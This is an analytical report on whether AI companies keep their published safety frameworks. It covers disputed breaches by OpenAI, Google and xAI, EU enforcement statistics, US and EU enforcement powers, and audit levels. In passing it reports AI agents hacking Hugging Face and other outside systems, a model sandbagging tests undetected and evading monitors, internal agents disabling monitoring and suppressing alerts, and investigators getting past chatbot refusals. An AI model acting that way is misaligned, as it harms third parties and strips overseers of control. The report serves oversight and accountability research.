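The best documented accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. At that threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several safeguards, including some against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's defence relies on the neighbouring column, which describes the risk and where OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions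 without human direction.

This reading makes some sense, since a safeguard against a risk has little use if the risk can't arise. Before the dispute, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the rule much as the Midas Project later did, listing the misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but with the word "probably".

Two other passages in the framework count against OpenAI. A separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with that capability is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that entry. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. A model's lack of autonomy is therefore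 a claim for OpenAI to defend in its Safeguards Report, the internal document that its safety advisers review, and not a reason to skip the report.

In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", because it did not check the model's actions in real time. OpenAI had relied on substitute tests to judge long-range autonomy. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results.

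The card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI's own hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

On a plain reading of the framework, OpenAI broke the commitment, and its own description of the monitoring proves it. On OpenAI's narrower reading, nobody can tell whether the trigger occurred, because the company had no good test for it. "Shown broken" is the better code because the list of safeguards contains no autonomy condition and OpenAI published its reading only on the day it released the model. A careful second coder could still choose "not observable", but neither reading supports "shown kept".

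Later events made the question more important but did not settle it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place.

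In September, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". OpenAI has therefore kept to its narrower reading, though the rule applied to this model on either reading. This consistency is slightly in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't show how the company understood the rule before February.

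### Google's Deep Think and xAI's coding model

Gallagher describes the next two cases on behalf of the Midas Project. Google had promised to re-evaluate a model whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". After the February 2026 update, Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

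The trigger very probably occurred, but comparing Deep Think with the standard model exaggerates the size of the change, because Deep Think spends longer on each problem, which tends to raise scores by itself. Comparing it with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. One reasoning test also can't show whether the model had become better at anything dangerous, which the new evaluations would be meant to test.

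The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google pointed to its existing evaluations and replied that it had also run additional ones, which it said confirmed that the model was safe to launch. The clause that Gallagher quotes is a promise to carry out evaluations, which a company can keep without publishing anything. Google kept this commitment if it ran the tests before launch, but probably didn't if it ran them afterwards or ran only a few minor checks. Its statement alone can't settle this, so the code is "not observable". Dated results would be enough to change the code.

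xAI's case is simpler because both the rule and the result are numbers. In its framework of August 2025, xAI set a limit on dishonesty. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict what they believe when they are under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

xAI didn't dispute the score. It replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. That is a good objection to the exemption, but a coder doesn't need to decide how dangerous the model was. The question is whether xAI had exempted coding models before it released one. Gallagher reports no such exemption, so the code is "shown broken".

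xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher describes as having "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The limit applies to dishonesty, so the sentence makes sense only if 49% is the rate of lying. In that case xAI kept its commitment, but barely. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score would be about 1.6 percentage points, so another sample of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. A company that wanted to act on the risk, and not merely stay under the number, would aim for a safety margin.

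### The missing risk tiers

The newest accusation against OpenAI is weaker than its headline suggests. In May 2026, the company published a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. The company had not published a risk tier in any category for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

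Forlini describes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in every category, but the framework's wording is looser. OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but doesn't promise to publish the tiers themselves. It hasn't defined tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach exploratory.

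OpenAI had also published equivalent information on some of the risks. The highest cyber tier has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that threshold. Readers can therefore infer that Astra belongs in Tier 3 for cyberattacks. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons likewise repeat the older framework's High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

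The accusation is strongest on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. OpenAI says in the newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. A model is in Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.

The Astra card contains evidence on this question. OpenAI reported that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. If OpenAI uses the tiers as described, it must have a view on whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably". The card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no added tiers.

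The accusation therefore has to be checked as three separate claims. Outsiders can't observe whether OpenAI uses its tiers to estimate the risk of losing control. It is arguable whether OpenAI published "details", since its results on deception and monitoring may qualify. The framework contains no promise to publish a tier for every category, so OpenAI can't have broken one. The framework may be too vague to be much use, but that is a flaw in the text rather than evidence that OpenAI violated it.

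The Midas Project's count of three violations also needs care, because all three depend on the same reading of one clause in the framework. The same omission in three releases may be three violations in law, but if the group has misread the clause, none of them is a violation.

| Case | Code | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment safeguards | Broken, though a second coder might disagree | A document from before the release showing that OpenAI already read the rule narrowly |
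| Deep Think, new evaluations | Not observable | Dated results from the additional tests |
| Grok Code Fast 1, dishonesty limit | Broken | An exemption for coding models that xAI wrote before the release |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, use of tiers for loss of control | Not observable | OpenAI's internal assessments |

Of these four lines, none was kept, two were broken and two are not observable, so compliance is between 0% and 50%. That range is almost useless as a measure of the companies' compliance, because an accuser chose the lines. Adding the four disclosure promises that OpenAI kept for GPT-5.3-Codex would raise it to between 50% and 75%. A fair score must include every triggered commitment in a framework, even those that nobody complains about.

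### When a company bears a cost

Keeping a promise is more convincing when it requires a sacrifice, since a company that wrote its framework only for show would avoid making one. OpenAI made several sacrifices in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had Critical cyber capability. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

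OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

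These steps are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes slow down, but not that it follows its framework. For a model with Critical cyber capability, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and some training and testing of Astra continued. Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to stop more work than it did.

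OpenAI could argue that it hadn't established that Astra was Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out. But it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for the same reason, and it would be strange to take more care over the lower threshold. The better defence is that the new controls were themselves the Critical standard, in which case the duty to halt ended as soon as OpenAI had specified them.

An outsider can't easily test OpenAI's commitment to halt. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work, and on 3 September it released Astra as a Critical model. The commitment is "not observable" until OpenAI explains which published or internal standard it applied and when it adopted that standard.

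Some of OpenAI's measures went beyond what its framework required. It kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, and it said its new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". But OpenAI may have taken these measures because of the attack on Hugging Face rather than its commitments. A company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has strong legal and commercial reasons to shut down the affected work, whatever it has promised. OpenAI cited both the attack and the findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools, so some of the measures made up for earlier gaps.

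Restricted releases raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that only a group of testers would at first have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The Preparedness Framework suggests limiting access to trusted users as one safeguard, so the restriction helps to show that OpenAI did something about the risk. But the framework doesn't require this step, and a company might restrict a model because of government pressure, fear of lawsuits or a shortage of computing power.

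In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections without proof that the risk was high. Its policy at the time required them once the company could no longer show that the risk was low. This is a better example of a company keeping a commitment despite the burden, and no public incident forced it to act.

Outsiders usually learn about a company's restraint from the company itself. They can see that a release is late or restricted, but they won't know about a paused training run unless someone announces it. Companies have good reason to publicise restraint that makes them look responsible and to keep quiet about restraint that might worry investors. A coder should therefore look for details that would be awkward to invent, such as dates, the names of delayed products or confirmation from customers who lost access.

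Simply counting breaches can also penalize a company for classifying a model cautiously. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability. The model had passed all three relevant tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient, and the company chose the stricter rating as a precaution. If it had rated the model below High, the rule on misalignment safeguards would not have applied, and the Midas Project would have had no basis for alleging a breach.

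Classification should therefore be scored separately, based on whether the company's rating of its model fits its published test results. OpenAI would get a "shown kept" for classification on the same release in which it probably broke the next commitment. A company that underrated its model to avoid breaking that next commitment would lose the point for classification, but only if it had published enough results for anyone to notice.

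## What complaints and enforcement cases reveal

Anyone who assesses an AI company's commitments one by one soon runs out of public evidence. Enforcement cases are an obvious next source because authorities can demand documents that outsiders never see. The European Commission has pursued member states for breaking EU law for decades, but its cases reveal much more about which breaches officials noticed and chose to pursue than about how often states broke the law.

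### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose a hospital schedules a doctor for 60 hours a week, although national law correctly limits her to an average of 48. She can complain to the European Commission. Officials there may also learn of the problem in other ways, for example through a press report or a petition to the European Parliament.

Commission officials often begin with an informal dialogue, formerly known as EU Pilot, in which they ask the government to explain and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the dialogue fails or officials skip it, the Commission can open the formal infringement procedure with a letter of formal notice, which sets out the suspected breach and asks for a reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, a legal argument with a deadline for complying. After that, it can take the state to the Court of Justice.

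A state that loses in Court usually pays nothing after the first ruling. If it still doesn't comply, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a lump sum, recurring payments or both. When a state has failed to notify the Commission of its national measures, the Commission can ask for a penalty the first time it takes the state to Court. The Commission can also drop a case at any point, even if the state hasn't fixed the problem.

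Few cases get as far as a penalty. The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) covers 9,051 infringement cases that the Commission opened between 2012 and 2023. It had closed 7,653 of them by the end of 2023:

| Last stage before closure | Cases | Share | Years to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 5,645 | 74% | 1.2 |
| Reasoned opinion | 1,743 | 23% | 2.3 |
| Referral to the Court | 165 | 2% | 2.5 |
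| First judgment | 87 | 1% | 4.7 |
| New formal notice after the judgment | 13 | 0.2% | 6 |

Only 100 of the closed cases (1.3%) produced a judgment, so a count of rulings would miss nearly everything the Commission pursued.

### Which breaches become cases

Of the 9,051 cases, 5,902 (about two-thirds) began automatically, because the Commission opened one every time a member state missed a deadline for notifying its national laws.

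Complaints from the public rarely lead to a formal case. The Commission registered 42,954 complaints over the same period and opened 572 complaint-based cases, about one for every 75 complaints. Thousands of complaints were ineligible, several people may complain about the same problem, and officials settle many matters informally, so the ratio exaggerates the problem. Still, a government whose hospitals overwork their doctors may avoid a case, while one that doesn't send in its paperwork is certain to face one.

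The European Commission's main infringement statistics exclude late notifications. On 1 December 2025, the Commission had 664 other single market cases open, ranging from eight against Latvia to 48 against Spain. It had opened 170 of these during the previous year: 90 for incorrect transposition of directives, 33 for incorrect application of directives, and 47 for incorrect application of regulations, decisions and the Treaties.

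Nearly three times as many of the new cases on directives concerned faulty legal texts as faulty practice. This probably reflects what officials can check from their desks, since Versluis found that many safety data sheets were faulty even though the laws were correct.

The mix of cases also changes too quickly to reflect changes in how states behave. Incorrect transposition made up 22% of new cases one year and 53% the next. Of the 90 new transposition cases, 22 concerned the recognition of professional qualifications and 19 weapons and defence products. The Commission had probably just finished checking many states' laws on those two subjects.

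### How the worse offender can have fewer cases

The number of cases on record depends on three things:

**recorded cases = breaches × chance of detection × chance of pursuit**

The chance of pursuit is the share of detected breaches on which the authority opens a case. If either chance differs between two states, comparing their case counts is misleading. This distortion is called detection bias. Two invented states show how large it can be:

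| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that break the 48-hour limit | 200 | 50 |
| Chance of detection | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of pursuit | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 2 | 10 |

State A has four times as many breaches as State B but a fifth as many cases. Its doctors may not know about the limit, or may fear for their jobs, like the workers in Falkner's dead-letter cases. In State B, strong trade unions send the Commission well-documented complaints, which are easier to pursue.

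Now suppose State A runs a publicity campaign. Fifty of its hospitals start to obey the limit, and the chance of detection rises to 40%. State A then has 150 breaches and 150 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 12 recorded cases, six times as many as before, even though more of its hospitals now obey the limit.

The European Commission cautions that case numbers may not give the full picture of a member state's compliance, because they also depend on factors such as the state's population and the size of its market. An analyst could easily adjust for population, but that wouldn't correct for a state whose workers never complain.

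### Two explanations for a fall in cases

The number of open single market cases fell by 21% in the five years to December 2025. In its Scoreboard, the European Commission attributes the fall to more intensive use of informal dialogue, but elsewhere in the document it says only that the trends "may be related" to it. If informal dialogue does explain the fall, states may be breaking the law as often as before, with officials settling more of the breaches before they are counted.

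The timing gives this account some support. In 2017 the Commission decided to use the dialogue more selectively. It had 660 cases open in December 2018 and about 840 in 2020, a figure implied by the later 21% fall to 664. The number of open cases therefore rose after the Commission cut back on dialogue and fell once it used dialogue more. Measured from 2018 instead of 2020, the number did not fall.

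The political scientists R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone offer a less flattering explanation in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023). They argue that, from the mid-2000s, the Commission's leaders deliberately held back from bringing infringement cases against states because the cases were eroding governments' support for new EU laws. In their account, informal dialogue helped the leaders prevent new cases. Their evidence concerns an earlier and longer decline, so it doesn't settle what happened after 2020.

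Both explanations could be true, since an official may like dialogue because it works and because it avoids a fight. According to the European Court of Auditors, 74% of the dialogues closed between 2012 and 2023 ended with the state complying, and another 23% led to an infringement case. The Commission neither obtained compliance nor opened a case in only about 3%, which helps narrow down where political restraint could operate.

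The Commission has more room for restraint before a dialogue begins. Apart from the ineligible complaints and the 4,621 it pursued, it had closed or was still examining about 31,000. Many were probably weak, but an official who wanted to avoid trouble with a government could do so most easily at this stage, and the published figures can't be used to separate weak complaints from inconvenient ones. The Commission also judges for itself whether a dialogue has ended in compliance.

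### Years of delay

Cases that were open in December 2025 had lasted 44.5 months on average, against the European Commission's target of 36. States took an average of 64 months to comply with a Court ruling, twice as long as five years earlier. The target is 18 months, and only Malta, Poland and Slovakia met it.

These averages include delays by both the state and the Commission, and one old case can change them a lot. The Netherlands cut its average time for complying with rulings by 99.5 months in a single year. Twenty-five cases concern states' air transport agreements with Russia, which governments can hardly renegotiate now that Russia has invaded Ukraine.

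The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the Commission had become better at detecting and correcting infringements but still took too long to close cases. Informal dialogues were meant to be quick but took an average of 28.4 months in 2023. The Commission missed its one-year target for handling complaints in 38% of cases between 2012 and 2023. In 2023, 72% of cases about missing or partial notifications took longer than the target of a year, although these are the simplest to prove. The auditors also found states that had paid penalties for several years without correcting the breach.

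In its reply, the European Commission accepted nine of the auditors' ten recommendations. It argued that complex cases need time, that states deserve a fair chance to respond and that cases must withstand scrutiny in Court. It refused to report each year on whether it met its own targets, because officials might then put speed before thoroughness.

The worry is reasonable, but the Commission grades member states on their delays every year, and it is hard to see why the public should know less about the Commission's own delays.

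### Who can enforce an AI company's promises

No authority can penalise a company merely for breaking the Seoul commitments. Officials need a law that makes the commitments binding, or one that forbids misleading people about them.

| Law | Enforcer | Main powers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Civil lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Civil lawsuit | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
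| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and testimony, seek binding orders | Generally no fine for a first violation |
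| California's Unfair Competition Law | State attorney general, among others | Lawsuit for court orders and repayment | Up to $2,500 per violation |

For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the maximum under the EU AI Act would be at least 3%. But the EU's fines are for breaking the Act, and a company that departs from its own framework might still comply with the Act in some other way. Under SB 53, the departure can itself be a violation.

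In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can also file formal complaints about the model's provider with the AI Office. These companies may notice problems that ordinary users would miss, but they depend on the provider and may not want to anger it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to serious risks.

The FTC, which protects American consumers, doesn't need an AI law to act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*). A company also needs a reasonable basis for objective claims before it makes them. If it tells customers that its agents run in isolated environments, for example, the FTC could ask what evidence it had when it made the claim. A vague promise to develop AI responsibly would be much harder to pursue.

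California's attorney general may have another means of enforcement against OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### The public record so far

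These are the main public accusations and official actions in 2026 that bear on AI companies' safety promises:

| Date | Who acted | Against | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Midas Project | OpenAI | Accusation that it broke SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| August | Several state attorneys general | OpenAI | Demand for information about the attack on Hugging Face |
| Early September | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Formal investigation |
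| 14 September | Midas Project | OpenAI | Accusation that it broke SB 53 by leaving out risk tiers |
| 30 September | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Subpoena |
| 30 September | FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Confirmation of an investigation |
| 14 October | FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal demands for documents |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Lawsuit |

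The Midas Project also accused Google and xAI of breaking their frameworks, but none of these official actions names either company. The EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information in August, though a request is not in itself an allegation of a breach.

The state attorneys general argued that the July attack on Hugging Face showed OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the model behind the attack as "released", although OpenAI was still testing it internally. Observers should check official complaints as they would any other accusation, because they can contain mistakes.

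According to Brinsa, the FTC opened its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The agency confirmed the investigation only on 30 September (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026)). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported the formal demands. According to a source in Curi's report, cited by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials fits an inquiry into whether the companies' claims matched what they did, but the FTC hasn't accused either company of anything.

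California has gone furthest. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, so the case comes close to accusing the company of decoupling what it said from what it did.

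The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that other laws forbid, so Bonta could still rely on SB 53 in the case. No court has yet imposed a penalty under SB 53 itself.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two would owe a total of $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations, but the total could be far larger if it counted every misled user. Bonta also wants court orders and the surrender of profits, which may matter more to OpenAI than the per-violation penalty.

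*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for instance, accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that the product was safe. These cases concern a consumer product and don't depend on whether OpenAI followed its safety framework, so the table excludes them. Including them would double the number of entries against OpenAI, so an observer should decide what to include before comparing companies.

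### Why OpenAI has the longest record

OpenAI appears in every row of the table. It may have behaved worst, but its breaches may also have been the easiest to notice. Its models attacked a technology company that could detect the intrusion and describe it publicly. OpenAI also publishes detailed system cards, which critics search for broken promises.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Being singled out would be no defence if OpenAI broke the law, but the possibility is a good reason not to rank companies by the lawsuits against them.

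Anthropic had its own incidents during evaluations with an outside partner. Three of its models reached the real systems of three organisations because someone had left the test machines connected to the internet. According to Brinsa, the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own transcripts. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing.

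The California case also gives a rare indication of how many incidents go undisclosed. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents to the public. The true share could be lower, because investigators know only about the incidents that OpenAI noticed and reported to them. However, an incident isn't necessarily a broken commitment, and there is no comparable figure for any other developer.

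Politics can make enforcement more or less likely. California and New York elect their attorneys general, who may gain more from suing a famous company than an obscure one, but may also hesitate to sue a large local employer. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. This is one of the clearest breaches on record, yet no official action in the table mentions it.

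### What an empty record can mean

Most AI companies have no public enforcement record. This is reassuring only to the extent that breaches are likely to lead to public cases. If each breach has a 5% chance of leading to one, a company that breaks ten commitments still has about a 60% chance of a clean record (0.95¹⁰). With a 50% chance per breach, the chance of a clean record falls to about 0.1%.

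A missing framework is likely to be noticed because anyone can check the company's website. The absence of complaints or enforcement cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the companies SB 53 covers have published something. It is very weak evidence that companies keep their promises about how staff run internal tests, because outsiders are unlikely to detect a breach.

The laws are also new. SB 53 has applied for 11 months, and the EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months. Even the infringement cases that the Commission closed after a single formal letter took more than a year. At that pace, few AI cases are likely to finish before 2028, whether or not companies keep their promises.

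*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the duty to follow a framework applies even when nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI's missing safeguards could still violate the law.

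An authority may also be acting without the public's knowledge. The FTC had been investigating for weeks or months before it told the public. An authority may also settle a problem with a phone call, as the Commission often does through its informal dialogues. Regulators could make their records much more useful by publishing how many complaints they received and how many inquiries they opened and closed, even without naming companies. An authority that received 40 complaints and opened no inquiries would warrant very different questions from one that received no complaints.

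### Measures that work with a handful of cases

Because there are so few cases, a company's response to an accusation is more informative than the number of accusations it has faced. An observer can measure how long the company takes to answer and to correct the problem, and whether it repeats the breach. A single case is enough to begin. These measures are less affected by detection bias because they start after someone has noticed the problem, but they still omit problems that nobody noticed.

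The time to answer should run until the company provides the information requested, since its first reply may contain almost nothing. Bonta's office served its subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the lawsuit 47 days later, Bonta complained that the company had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, OpenAI still hadn't provided the information he requested by then. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

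A company's announcement that it has fixed a problem is not a good end point for measuring how long the correction took. On 26 August, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments further, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. In October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those failures may have happened before the August changes took effect, so they don't prove that the changes failed, but they show why an observer should wait for outside confirmation or a period of successful operation. Payment of a fine is no better as an end point, because some EU states paid for years without complying.

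Documents are easier. xAI took 191 days after the Seoul deadline to publish a full framework, and anyone can verify that figure.

A breach should count as a repeat only if the company already knew about the earlier one. OpenAI left risk tiers out of three releases between June and early September, but Fortune didn't report the Midas Project's accusation until 14 September. Even if the Midas Project has interpreted the framework correctly, these omissions are three instances of one uncorrected problem. If OpenAI left the tiers out of another release after the accusation, that would be stronger evidence that it had chosen not to follow that interpretation, though it might have done so because it disagreed.

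The time a regulator takes should be measured separately from the time a company takes. California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is fast by EU standards, but a court may take years to decide whether OpenAI broke the law. An observer who recorded only the total length of the case would attribute the court's delays to the company. The Commission's averages have a similar flaw, because they partly attribute the Commission's own delays to member states.

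## Inspections, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

A prosecutor can subpoena information from inside an AI company, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Outsiders can also learn about the company's practices by testing its released product, reviewing its work with its permission, reading its incident reports or hearing from its staff.

| Source | Who gets access | What they can check | What the public sees | Who can suppress it |
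|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product inspection | Anyone with an account | Safeguards on released products | Whatever the tester publishes | The tester |
| Audit or outside review | Reviewers the company admits | Internal documents, data and decisions | A report, often with redactions | Usually the company |
| Incident report | The company's own staff | Single failures that someone noticed | The company's account | The company, unless a victim speaks or a law requires a report |
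| Whistleblowing | Current and former employees | Whatever their jobs let them see | Press reports, or nothing if a regulator keeps the matter confidential | The company, through contracts and fear of dismissal |

### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by asking for help planning attacks. All four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but assembling it without the chatbots would have taken weeks or months.

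The investigators triggered the chatbots' safeguards every time. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round these measures with common techniques. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded four working safeguards, much as the Dutch inspectors would have found near-perfect compliance if they had counted only the safety data sheets.

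None of the companies decided what GAO published, but GAO's table of results labels the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product produced which result. Even with the names, a ranking would be unfair because the plans concerned different kinds of attack. One success on each platform shows that a persistent user could get past the safeguards, but not how often such users succeed or whether one company's safeguards are harder to bypass.

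These tests cover only one part of a safety framework, the promise to prevent misuse of a released model. GAO's investigators couldn't see whether a company had tested the model properly before release, how well it protected the weights, what its staff did with unreleased models or who approved the launch. Even if a model complies with a harmful request, the company hasn't necessarily broken its framework. Most frameworks concentrate on very severe risks, and a plan for a conventional attack may fall below their thresholds. To show a breach, an observer would first have to find a clause that promised to block this kind of request.

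The results also go out of date quickly. GAO completed its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, and by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had newer flagship models. If GAO put the same requests to every platform twice a year and named the companies, outsiders could at least see whether the safeguards were improving.

### What an audit could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts audit an AI company as a whole, verifying its safety claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would need secure access to staff and to confidential material, including training records and information about how the company uses its computing hardware. The audits would also cover models that the company uses only internally, which GAO could not have tested.

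Audits vary in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation |
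| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to models, samples of test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sloppy work, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

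At the first level, AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit cannot detect gaps between documentation and actual practice. Checking whether staff follow a framework therefore requires at least an AAL-2 audit. In one of their sample findings for AAL-2, the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure.

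An AAL-2 audit could have helped resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI's staff interpreted the rule on misalignment safeguards before the release, whereas auditors could have looked for records of that interpretation. The auditors might still have missed a problem in an area they didn't sample, and they would have had to assume that OpenAI wasn't actively deceiving them.

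In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, if companies invested in it. They did not expect the two higher levels to be achievable before 2027. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

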